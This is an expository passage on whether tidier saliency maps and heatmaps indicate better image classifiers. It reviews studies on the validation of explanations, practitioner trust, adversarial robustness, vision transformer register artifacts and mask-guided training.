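In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent uses rewards to learn how to act, often in a video game. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers in this field and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. In 40 of the claims, researchers used a map to explain what an agent had learned. Only three of the 46 claims had further experimental evidence.

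Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and according to a well-known account, agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall. A saliency map highlighted a gap in the bricks, suggesting that the agent was aiming for it. If so, the highlight should follow the gap when the bricks move. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight grew stronger in one direction and weaker in the other, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

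In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, enemies seemed to get brighter on the saliency map as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not confirm this. The correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across five enemies, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect. The researchers had seen a pattern that was not there, even though they were studying this kind of mistake. They tested two games and one kind of agent, so their results don't show how many of the 46 published claims are wrong.

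In a broader survey of explanation methods, Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced a method at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing, and one in five included a user study.

A later survey found a much lower rate of user studies. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", which left 253 papers. They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested explanations with people. The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include the common phrase "user study". Suh and colleagues noted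 that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. The rest of the gap may come from which papers each survey included, since Nauta and colleagues counted only papers from selective conferences that introduced a method.

User studies are not always serious tests either. Many of the 128 papers asked people only whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative, and 13 did not report how many people took part.

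Both surveys measured how researchers test explanations. They didn't count how many papers treat a clean heatmap as evidence of a better model, so they don't show how common that argument is.

### What people who build models say and do

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners, mostly data scientists or machine learning engineers, from 20 companies. Those who built models often checked whether a model was plausible by ranking the features that drove its decisions. They said that comparing models was crucial and that they did it often, but Hong and colleagues found no established method or common set of tools for it, so practitioners may often rely on informal judgement.

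The interviews also suggest a motive for choosing attractive explanations. Many participants said that persuading colleagues to trust a model often came before their other reasons for explaining it. A few implied that including an explanation could reassure people, whatever it showed. However, one participant who had tried LIME complained that its results changed greatly from run to run. The participants' examples were mostly about ranked features, not heatmaps, and interviews capture only what people remember and are willing to report.

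For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems with data, then planted such problems in a census dataset used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average. They then watched eleven data scientists use charts from one of two popular tools to explore the data and a trained model. One tool plots the effect of each feature in a model simple enough to allow it. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the features.

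The charts showed a spike at age 38, but only four of the 11 participants found it suspicious. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These charts were as tidy as the real ones but much less plausible. People who saw them were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deploying it.

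Every group saw charts, so the survey cannot show how much the charts increased people's willingness to deploy a model. Some participants gave other reasons for deploying, such as good performance figures and their own experience with similar numbers. Others refused because there was, as one put it, "no confidence interval, no overall test score". People with more machine learning experience gave lower deployment ratings, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. The study used tables of data and showed each person only one model, so nobody saw an image heatmap or chose between models.

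None of these studies recorded a developer choosing a checkpoint by its heatmap. Published papers cannot show whether this happens, because a researcher may pick a model by its accuracy and add the heatmap afterwards. The experiment by Im and colleagues comes closest, but its participants chose between two models prepared for the experiment. Better evidence would come from logs of real projects that record which checkpoints a team considered, which maps and test scores it had seen before choosing, and which checkpoint it kept.

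### Why a good picture persuades

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that careful researchers could come to trust such pictures because a vivid picture makes people feel they understand something, whether or not it represents that thing faithfully. Saliency maps are especially likely to have this effect because they often trace edges, which also attract human attention.

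Leavitt and Morcos also argue that nobody can inspect a map for every combination of model, image and setting, so researchers look at a few and may favour the ones that fit their ideas, deliberately or not. The two compared visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people reveal their own preoccupations by describing what they see in an inkblot.

A calculation shows how much selection can weaken the evidence. Suppose a paper prints four convincing maps, and let $p$ be the share of photographs for which a network's map looks convincing. If the researchers picked four photographs at random, the chance that all four look convincing is $p^4$. If they looked at 30 and printed the best four, they needed only four convincing maps among the 30, and the chance is

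$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{30}{k}p^k(1-p)^{30-k}$$

| Share of convincing maps | Four random photographs | Best four of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16% | 88% |
| 60% | 13% | nearly 100% |

The second network is 81 times as likely as the first to produce four convincing maps when the photographs are random, but only about 1.1 times as likely when they are selected. A reader who sees four convincing maps from selected photographs therefore learns almost nothing about which network produced them. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing examples at random and stating how they chose them.

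Leavitt and Morcos also described tests of whether image networks need units that are easy to interpret, such as those that respond mainly to pictures of cats. Removing single units gave mixed results, so Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on units' selectivity for one class. The networks mostly did not need this selectivity, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance. A developer who preferred the network with the most recognisable cat detectors could therefore have chosen the worse one.

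They support their argument with case studies and did not measure how often pictures mislead researchers. The survey by Kaur and colleagues somewhat supports the idea of false comprehension. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score in the single-prediction charts meant, yet many were ready to draw conclusions from those charts.

### Why researchers should still look

Leavitt and Morcos accepted the use of pictures and considered intuition essential for finding hypotheses. They objected only to leaving that intuition unverified. Atrey and colleagues similarly called saliency maps an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one.

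The best argument for visual inspection is that it takes little effort and can reveal faults nobody thought to test for. If every wolf in a test set stands in snow, the test results will not reveal that a model is detecting snow rather than wolves, but a few heatmaps may. In the game Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. When Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score, the agent earned fewer points, and in some versions far fewer. The maps had pointed to a real and unexpected dependence. But they could not show how the agent used the score, because they looked much the same across the altered versions even though the agent's results differed.

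The harm a misleading map does depends on how the researcher uses it. A researcher who tests a hypothesis based on it wastes an experiment, but if the researcher uses it to choose which model to ship, users can end up with the worse one. It is therefore worth investigating when a map highlights the snow behind an animal, even though the saliency method might be at fault, and a map that highlights the animal itself isn't enough reason to stop investigating.

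Atrey and colleagues recommended a standard form for turning an impression into a testable claim, with slots for what the map highlights, what the model has supposedly learned, and the behaviour that should follow. For the developer with the two foxes, the claim would be that the map highlights the animal because the network has learned what foxes look like, so the network should recognise them in unfamiliar places. The developer can test this by running both networks on foxes pasted into photographs of streets, beaches and living rooms. If the network with the speckled map does just as well, the compact patch was no reason to prefer the other network.

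## What a cleaner map can reveal: robustness and attention artifacts

Sometimes the network with the cleaner map is better at something. Two known changes to a network clean up its maps and also alter its behaviour. One is training the network to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. The other is giving a vision transformer, a type of network now common for images, some spare places to store intermediate results. In both cases the network changes and the method that draws the map stays the same, so the difference between the maps reflects a difference between the networks.

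### Distance to the decision boundary

Attackers can easily fool ordinary image classifiers with slight alterations, like the one that made a network label a panda a busby. Adversarial robustness is resistance to such attacks. The standard way to achieve it is adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each training image $x_k$ and then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce its error $\ell$ on the altered image:

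$$\min_\theta \sum_{k} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_k+\delta),\,y_k\big)$$

Here $y_k$ is the correct label and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. The animal tends to be recognisable in a robust network's raw gradient map, while an ordinary network's map looks like static. Nobody designed adversarial training to have this effect. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a classifier simple enough to solve exactly.

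The classifier computes a score $S(x) = w^\top x$ and answers "fox" if the score is positive and "not a fox" if it is negative. The decision boundary is where the score is zero. The shortest change that takes an image there points straight along $w$ or straight against it, because any sideways movement leaves the score as it was. The distance to the boundary is therefore

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

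The gradient of the score is $w$, so the map of this classifier is simply its weights. Etmann and colleagues measured how closely a map matches its image by their alignment:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x^\top \nabla S(x)|}{\lVert \nabla S(x)\rVert}$$

Replacing the gradient with $w$ turns the second formula into the first. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x = (2, 1)$, and the weights are $w = (3, 4)$. The score is $3\cdot 2 + 4\cdot 1 = 10$ and the length of $w$ is 5, so the alignment is 2. The distance is also 2. Moving the image by $(-1.2, -1.6)$, a step of length 2, takes it to $(0.8, -0.6)$, where the score is $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$.

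A classifier with weights $(4, -3)$, which also have length 5, gives the same image a score of 5, so its distance and alignment are both 1. Its weights point 63° away from the image, compared with 27° for the other classifier. An attacker can fool it with a change half as large, and its map looks less like the image.

In earlier examples, resemblance to the photograph was a warning sign, because methods such as gradient times input copy the photograph into the map. The raw gradient does not do this. If two networks share an architecture and one has a raw gradient map that looks more like the photograph, the difference must come from the weights.

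Alignment also differs slightly from tidiness. Etmann and colleagues warned that in images of handwritten digits, black pixels add nothing to the product of image and gradient, whatever the map shows there. They also warned that the measure depends on how the software encodes colours. In photographs, though, a well-aligned map tends to show the object's outlines and parts, which viewers perceive as clean.

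### Why the link weakens in deep networks

Adding a constant to a classifier's scores can change an image's distance to the boundary without changing its alignment. If the classifier with weights $(3, 4)$ subtracts 5 from every score, the image's score falls from 10 to 5 and its distance to the boundary falls from 2 to 1. The weights, the map and the alignment of 2 stay the same.

Deep networks contain many such constants, called biases. Etmann and colleagues showed that in a ReLU network the score for each label $i$ splits into a part that depends on alignment and a part that comes from the biases:

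$$S_i(x) = x^\top\nabla S_i(x) + \beta_i(x)$$

Having more than two labels loosens the link further. The easiest route to a wrong answer depends on the difference between the winning label's score and that of its closest rival, but a saliency map normally shows the gradient for the winning label alone. Write $g$ for that gradient, $d$ for the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and $\beta$ for the difference between their bias parts. If $\tilde\rho$ is the distance to the boundary as estimated from a linear approximation around the image, then

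$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \lVert x\rVert\,\left\lVert \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert} - \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right\rVert + \frac{|\beta|}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

If the two extra terms in this inequality are small, poor alignment means that the boundary is close and the network is fragile at that image. The classifier with the subtracted 5 shows that good alignment doesn't guarantee that the boundary is far away, but a developer who prefers the cleaner map is assuming that it does.

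To test how well the link holds in practice, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST digits and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven settings. They made the networks more robust by penalising large gradients instead of using adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median distance to the decision boundary on both datasets, although it eventually levelled off on MNIST. When they compared individual images within one MNIST network, the better-aligned images were also harder to attack, but there was no visible correlation within an ImageNet network.

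A clean map for one photograph of a fox is therefore very weak evidence of how hard that photograph is to attack. Averages are more informative, so a developer would have to compare the two networks over many photographs.

### What robust training does to the gradient

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's 2021 result that an ordinary classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its accuracy and training loss stay the same. Ordinary training evaluates the network's outputs at the training images, and functions with very different gradients can produce the same outputs there. Adversarial training also evaluates outputs at nearby points, which limits the gradients.

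Even then, adding the same function of the image to every label's score changes the gradient of each score without changing any of the probabilities or the effect of any attack. The function cancels out of the difference between two scores, so mapping the gradient of that difference is a safer way to compare networks.

There is also evidence that robust networks have more accurate gradient maps. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) pointed out that the decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces. The gradient at an image may be perpendicular to the extension of a piece that lies elsewhere, and then it doesn't show the smallest change to the image that would change the network's answer. They proved that this error is small when the gradient changes slowly around the image, as is typical of robust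 networks. On ImageNet, the average gap between the ordinary gradient map and one computed at the nearest boundary they could find was 8.48 for a standard network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three robust ones.

Wang and colleagues also used the boundary to build new saliency methods. One applies Integrated Gradients with the nearest misclassified version of the image as the baseline, instead of a black picture. It produced sharper and more concentrated maps even for networks that were not robust. A developer who used it for one fox map and ordinary Integrated Gradients for the other could easily attribute the sharper map to a more robust network rather than to the better method.

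Sparsity, meaning that most of the map is close to zero, depends more specifically on the kind of attack the network is trained to resist. In a linear classifier, an attacker who may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. An attacker who may make any change of overall length up to $\varepsilon$ can lower it by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. The weights $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ both have length 5, so they are equally exposed to the second attacker. But their absolute values add up to 7 and 5, so the sparse weights are safer against the first. Training against per-pixel changes therefore pushes a network towards sparse gradients, unlike training against changes of limited overall length.

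Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the network and the dataset grow and the permitted change shrinks, a close variant of adversarial training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises a combination of its complexity and the average sum of its absolute gradients. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet followed the same pattern. Training against per-pixel changes made the gradients sparser, while in a separate comparison, training against changes of limited length did not. Two robust networks can therefore differ in how sparse their maps are because they were trained against different kinds of changes.

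A robust network may also use different evidence than a standard one. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* cites earlier work in which robust networks relied more on shape, and that reliance could give their maps more structure.

Attackers can exploit the real structure in these gradients. In a model inversion attack, they try to reconstruct private training data, such as a person's face, from a trained network. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows gradients from several face-recognition networks, and those of the adversarially trained ones trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face. It also cites evidence that networks are easier to invert when their gradients follow the structure of real images more closely. So the clean map of a robust network reflects something the network learned, and this can be a drawback. The paper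 adds that robustness and recognisable gradients are linked in both directions, since training a network to have such gradients can make it more robust.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

The networks with the cleanest gradients are often worse at ordinary photographs. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared 12 networks with nine saliency methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Four of the networks were versions of ResNet-50:

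| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.15% | 0.35% |
| Attacked | 56.25% | 36.11% |
| Both, with a one-step attack | 77.31% | 69.02% |
| Both, with a five-step attack | 77.01% | 73.55% |

Training only on attacked images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and that of the other four architectures by 11 to 21 points. The two networks trained on both attacked and ordinary images avoided this loss. Averaged over all nine saliency methods, their maps located the object better than the ordinary network's maps, but not as well as those of the network trained only on attacked images, which was the least accurate of the group.

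The advantage of robust networks also depended on the saliency method. Their maps landed on the object significantly more often with the three methods based on pixel gradients, but not with Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM or methods that hide parts of the image. Grad-CAM maps of robust and ordinary networks looked alike for most photographs. A developer who uses Grad-CAM, which Nourelahi and colleagues recommended as the best method overall, probably couldn't tell from the maps that one network was robust.

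Two common tests of faithfulness also can't show which network has the better maps. The deletion test blanks out the highest-scoring pixels step by step and measures how much confidence remains; lower is better. The insertion test adds those pixels back to a blank image step by step; higher confidence is better. Robust networks are less confident to begin with. Average confidence was 0.56 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.89 for the ordinary one. The robust networks consistently scored better on the deletion test and worse on the insertion test. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88, so the tests mostly measured confidence.

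Networks lose more accuracy on ordinary images when they are trained to withstand larger changes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found that adversarial training failed when they started with large changes, but worked when they started with a network already robust to smaller ones. On MNIST, networks trained this way had more compact gradient maps, concentrated on the digit, and still classified 98% of ordinary digits correctly. On CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary accuracy was 87% for a network trained to withstand changes of 8 brightness levels out of 255, 75% at 16 levels and 33% at 32 levels. The study compared maps only for MNIST, so it does not show how the 33% network's maps looked.

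These figures are from 2020 and 2022, but Lunk and colleagues still observed the trade-off in 2026. In that work, training against very small changes reduced accuracy only slightly and already made the gradients sparser. The developer's two foxes come from networks with about the same accuracy, so if one network is also robust, the developer gets that robustness with little or no loss of accuracy.

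### Large shortcuts survive

Robustness rules out a shortcut only if an attacker could erase it. Suppose a network can recognise foxes by a faint fur texture or by a snowy background. The texture has a value of +0.05 for foxes and −0.05 for other animals, while the background has values of +0.5 and −0.5. An attacker who may change each value by 0.1 can reverse the texture but not the snow, so adversarial training makes the network ignore the fur and rely on the snow. Shaeiri and colleagues made a similar point about the number of pixels. A network that withstands changes to fewer than $m$ pixels is protected only from shortcuts that fit into fewer than $m$ pixels.

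Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this for linear regression with one set of features that determines the answer and another that is only correlated with it. Training against per-pixel changes made the model rely on the misleading features only if they were larger in scale than the true ones. Training against changes of limited total length made the model rely on them more, whatever their scale. The formulas above suggest why. If two equally large features both predict the label, the weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ give the same score, but the first pair has a length of 1 and the second has a length of 0.71. Spreading the weight makes the model harder to attack, but it also puts some weight on the misleading feature.

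The same paper tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary classifiers did. This matters to the developer, who wants a network that recognises foxes in new places. Nourelahi and colleagues note that robust networks generalise better to some kinds of unfamiliar images. These networks may still do worse than ordinary ones when the background is new.

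### Bright specks in the sky

A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, every token takes in information from the others, in proportions called attention weights. An extra token, the class token, collects a summary of the whole image. An attention map shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch in the last layer. Unlike a gradient map, it doesn't measure how changing a patch would change the model's answer.

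In many of these networks, the attention maps contain a few very bright specks in places such as empty sky. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, investigated them mainly in DINOv2, a family of networks trained on images without labels. They measured each token's norm, which is the length of the arrow described by its list of numbers. In the largest DINOv2 network, most tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150, or about six tokens on a grid of 256 patches. These high-norm tokens appeared around the 15th of 40 layers, only after a third of training, and mostly in patches that looked like their neighbours.

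To find out what the high-norm tokens contained, the researchers trained simple linear models to read information from single tokens.

| Information read from one token | Normal token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of its own patch | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |
| Model of car in the image | 10.8% correct | 85.2% correct |

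The high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patches but held a lot about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens as storage. If this is right, the token behind a bright speck in the sky above a fox may hold a summary of the whole picture, including the fox, so the speck doesn't mean that the network treats the sky as evidence.

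To give the network somewhere else to store such information, the researchers added a few tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. Registers take part in the attention layers like any other token, and the software discards them at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible specks, but the researchers used four in most experiments, which increased computation by less than 2%. The high norms and the stored information moved from the patches to the registers. In a separate test with one register, the register predicted the type of aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the high-norm patches of a network without registers.

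### Cleaner maps, nearly the same scores

Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of network with and without registers: DeiT-III from labels, OpenCLIP from captions and DINOv2 from images alone. Registers made the maps visibly cleaner for all three, but the benchmark scores changed much less evenly. In the table, segmentation means assigning every pixel to a category, and object discovery means finding the main object without labels, using LOST, a method that compares patches with one another. Higher scores are better throughout.

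| Network | Registers | Classification (ImageNet) | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | no | 84.7 | 38.9 | 11.7 |
| DeiT-III | yes | 84.7 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | no | 78.2 | 26.6 | 38.8 |
| OpenCLIP | yes | 78.1 | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | no | 84.3 | 46.6 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 | yes | 84.8 | 47.9 | 55.4 |

Networks with messy maps had classified images almost as well as those with clean ones. The class token can collect a summary of the image wherever the network has stored it, so storing it in a patch of sky instead of a register makes little difference. Object discovery needs each token to describe its own patch, so a few tokens that describe the whole image can mislead it. When the researchers left out the high-norm tokens, the others held about the same information on position and pixels with and without registers. This probably explains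 why segmentation, which scores every pixel, improved only slightly.

OpenCLIP's maps also became cleaner, but object discovery got slightly worse on all three datasets the researchers tried. The specks had not been visible in the internal values that LOST used for this network, so LOST was not affected by the problem that the cleaner maps fixed.

DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, has clean attention maps without registers. It scored 61.9 on the same object discovery test, still ahead of DINOv2 with registers. A developer who chose between the two by their attention maps would have picked the better network for finding objects, but would have given up the one that Darcet and colleagues praised for its strong results in segmentation and depth estimation.

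### The 2026 reassessment

Several of these findings were less general than they seemed. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and extended them to more networks in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*. They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 network, including that its high-norm tokens hold little local information and much global information. Registers again cleaned up its attention maps, and classification accuracy rose slightly in all four sizes of DINOv2, from 86.90% to 87.29% in the largest. They could not repeat this comparison for other families because only DINOv2 had published versions with registers.

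Specks in an attention map do not always mark high-norm tokens. In the second-largest DINOv2 network, the attention maps contained prominent specks where the tokens' norms were unremarkable. Darcet and colleagues had treated the two as the same thing because they nearly coincide in the largest network. A developer would therefore call the smaller network's attention map messy but a map of its token norms much cleaner.

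Model size did not determine whether high-norm tokens appeared, either. Darcet and colleagues had found them only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. High-norm tokens played different roles in hierarchical transformers, which process an image at several resolutions. In one called PVT, a high-norm token's position could be predicted from it with 100% accuracy, and these tokens were worse than normal ones for classifying the image, the reverse of the pattern in DINOv2. The same kind of bright spot can therefore have different causes in two architectures, and the researchers could not explain why such tokens arise.

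In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had already found that artifacts don't always have high norms. In OpenAI's CLIP and in OpenCLIP, the tokens that didn't fit their surroundings generally had lower norms than their neighbours. This conflicts with the high norms that the other two groups reported for OpenCLIP, possibly because the groups examined different versions of the network.

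Chen and colleagues also added registers to networks that were already trained. They noticed that the artifacts did not move when they shifted an image, so they averaged a network's tokens over shifted and mirrored copies of the image, after moving the tokens back into place. This removed most of the artifacts. They then trained a copy of the network, with 16 registers, to produce the averaged tokens from a single image. For one version of CLIP, segmentation scores rose by 5.0 and 3.6 points on two datasets, while depth estimation results were mixed. SmoothGrad also averages over altered copies, but it changes only the saliency map, whereas this method changed the network itself and improved its segmentation.

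*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) goes further by requiring no training. It finds the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and edits their activity while the network runs. Developers can use tools like these to clean up a network's attention maps long after training, so a clean map no longer indicates that the network was trained differently.

### When a tidier map is informative

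A cleaner saliency map can be a sign that a network is more robust to small changes in the image if the networks being compared share an architecture, their maps are made and displayed the same way, and the difference holds across many photographs. The maps also have to use pixel gradients, since Grad-CAM mostly hides the difference. A developer can measure robustness directly by attacking both networks and counting how many answers change, which also works for networks with messy maps. If the developer already knows that only one network had adversarial training, the maps add very little.

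For vision transformers, a cleaner attention map can indicate that each patch's token still describes that patch. This is useful to know for tasks that depend on individual patches, such as finding objects, but nearly irrelevant for choosing a classifier. The two versions of DeiT-III had visibly different attention maps, yet both got 84.7% on ImageNet.

Neither kind of cleaner map directly shows whether a network will recognise foxes in new places, which is what the developer wants to know. A network can resist every small attack and have no attention artifacts while still relying on snow in the background.

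## Whether heatmaps in the right place mean correct reasoning

Judging networks by where their heatmaps fall works in some cases, but in several experiments the networks with the best-placed maps did not do best on new data. A developer who has stopped trusting tidy heatmaps may judge them by location instead. If one network's map covers the fox and another's covers the snow, the first network seems to use the right evidence and should do better on foxes in new places. Localisation scores quantify this judgement.

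### Doctors and nurses

In the Grad-CAM experiment with doctors and nurses, heatmaps led the researchers to rebalance the training pictures, which raised the network's accuracy from 82% to 90%. The original network had mistaken female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, which was consistent with the heatmaps. Extra data cannot explain the gain, because the researchers kept the number of pictures per profession the same. However, the 90% is for a more balanced set of test pictures, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

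A localisation score would not have revealed this fault. If someone had marked the person as the relevant region, the biased network would have scored well, because a face is part of a person. The maps helped the researchers decide where to look, but to find out what was wrong, they also had to examine the network's mistakes and count the men and women in the training pictures.

### Training networks to look inside a mask

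Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, directly tested the link between where a network's saliency maps highlight and how well it generalises. They initially believed in this link. If it held, training a network to ignore everything outside the relevant region should improve both its maps and its results on new data.

They built three tasks, each with a shortcut that reverses between training and testing. In the first, the network has to tell whether a drawn image contains one cross or two. Every training image also contains a small box, in the bottom right corner if there are two crosses and in the bottom left if there is one. In the test images, the positions are swapped. The box's position is easier to learn than counting, and a network that relies on the box will get every test image wrong.

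The other two tasks use chest X-rays. In one, the network has to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. During training, 90% of the sick patients come from the first collection, and during testing 90% come from the second, so a network that has learned to recognise the collection will do badly. In the other, the network has to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut is whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

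Each task has masks that mark the relevant region. For the drawings, they cover the crosses. For the enlarged hearts, the mask is a circle that leaves out the edges of the image, and for pneumonia it consists of boxes around the signs of disease. A training method called GradMask uses the mask to add a penalty to the usual loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + \lambda\left\lVert \frac{\partial\,|\hat y_0-\hat y_1|}{\partial x}\odot(1-m)\right\rVert_2$$

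Here $m$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, $\hat y_0$ and $\hat y_1$ are the network's scores for the two answers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying the gradient by $1-m$ sets it to zero inside the mask, so the network can lower the penalty only by becoming less sensitive to pixels outside the mask.

The researchers compared GradMask with four other methods. RRR ("right for the right reasons") applies a similar penalty to the gradient of the log probabilities. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises the network if its internal summary of the image changes. The discriminator method trains a second network to detect the shuffling from that summary, and trains the first network to produce summaries that prevent detection. The simplest method trains the network only on images with shuffled backgrounds.

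To measure generalisation, the researchers used the AUC, which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means that every such pair is in the wrong order. To measure location, they took as many of the map's strongest pixels as the mask contains, called this set $A$, and compared it with the set of mask pixels $M$:

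$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A\cap M|}{|A\cup M|}$$

The results with the crosses supported the claim. An ordinary network quickly learned the position of the box and scored an AUC of 0 once the positions were swapped. ActDiff and the discriminator method taught the network to count crosses, while GradMask and RRR were unstable but kept it from relying on the box. Across training runs, higher overlap went with higher AUC. The exception was networks trained on shuffled backgrounds, which counted correctly even though their maps still highlighted the box. They had never seen an intact box in training, so they could not have learned what its position meant.

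The X-rays gave a different picture. The table shows averages over ten training runs, with the overlap measured on raw gradient maps.

| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Discriminator | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
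| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the overlap, which fits the claim. However, shuffling backgrounds gave the highest AUC but slightly less overlap than ordinary training. The differences in AUC are also small compared with the variation between runs.

In the pneumonia task, the ordinary network did far worse than chance because it had learned the shortcut. ActDiff raised its AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, the largest improvement in either task, while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask produced the best-placed maps, with an overlap of 0.17, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than chance. An ordinary network trained on data without the shortcut had the same overlap and an AUC of 0.76. The two networks were tested on different selections of images, but their overlap scores did not show which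 one could detect pneumonia.

Across the six methods in the table, the correlation between AUC and overlap is 0.40 for hearts and −0.21 for pneumonia. With six points each, either figure could easily be due to chance. Viviano and colleagues also plotted every individual run and found that the positive correlation seen in the drawings did not appear in the medical data. They came to doubt whether saliency maps could show that a model had overfitted.

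That conclusion has limits, some of which the researchers listed. They used small medical datasets with severe shifts between training and testing. In the heart task, the mask is a circle, so a map can score well without marking the heart. RRR also had little chance to work on the X-rays, because the automatic search for settings chose the weakest penalty available for both tasks.

The training methods also depended on data that a developer may not have. In the main experiments, the researchers chose the settings using validation images in which the shortcut was reversed. They then repeated the test with fixed settings and validation images that contained the same shortcut as the training images. On pneumonia, the ordinary network scored 0.92 on the validation images and 0.37 on the test images. ActDiff, the best method in the main experiments, scored 0.33 on the test images. Developers cannot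 count on these methods unless they have images without the shortcut, and they could use those images to compare networks directly.

### Random masks, better masks and learned masks

Researchers have run similar tests in visual question answering, where a network answers a written question about a picture. A method called HINT trains the network to rely on the parts of the picture that people considered important. The published accuracy was 46.7% with HINT and 40.1% without it, on a benchmark whose usual answers change between training and testing. However, *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports similar gains from training on randomly chosen regions, even when the regions changed in every round of training, so the network did not improve because it had learned to look in the right place.

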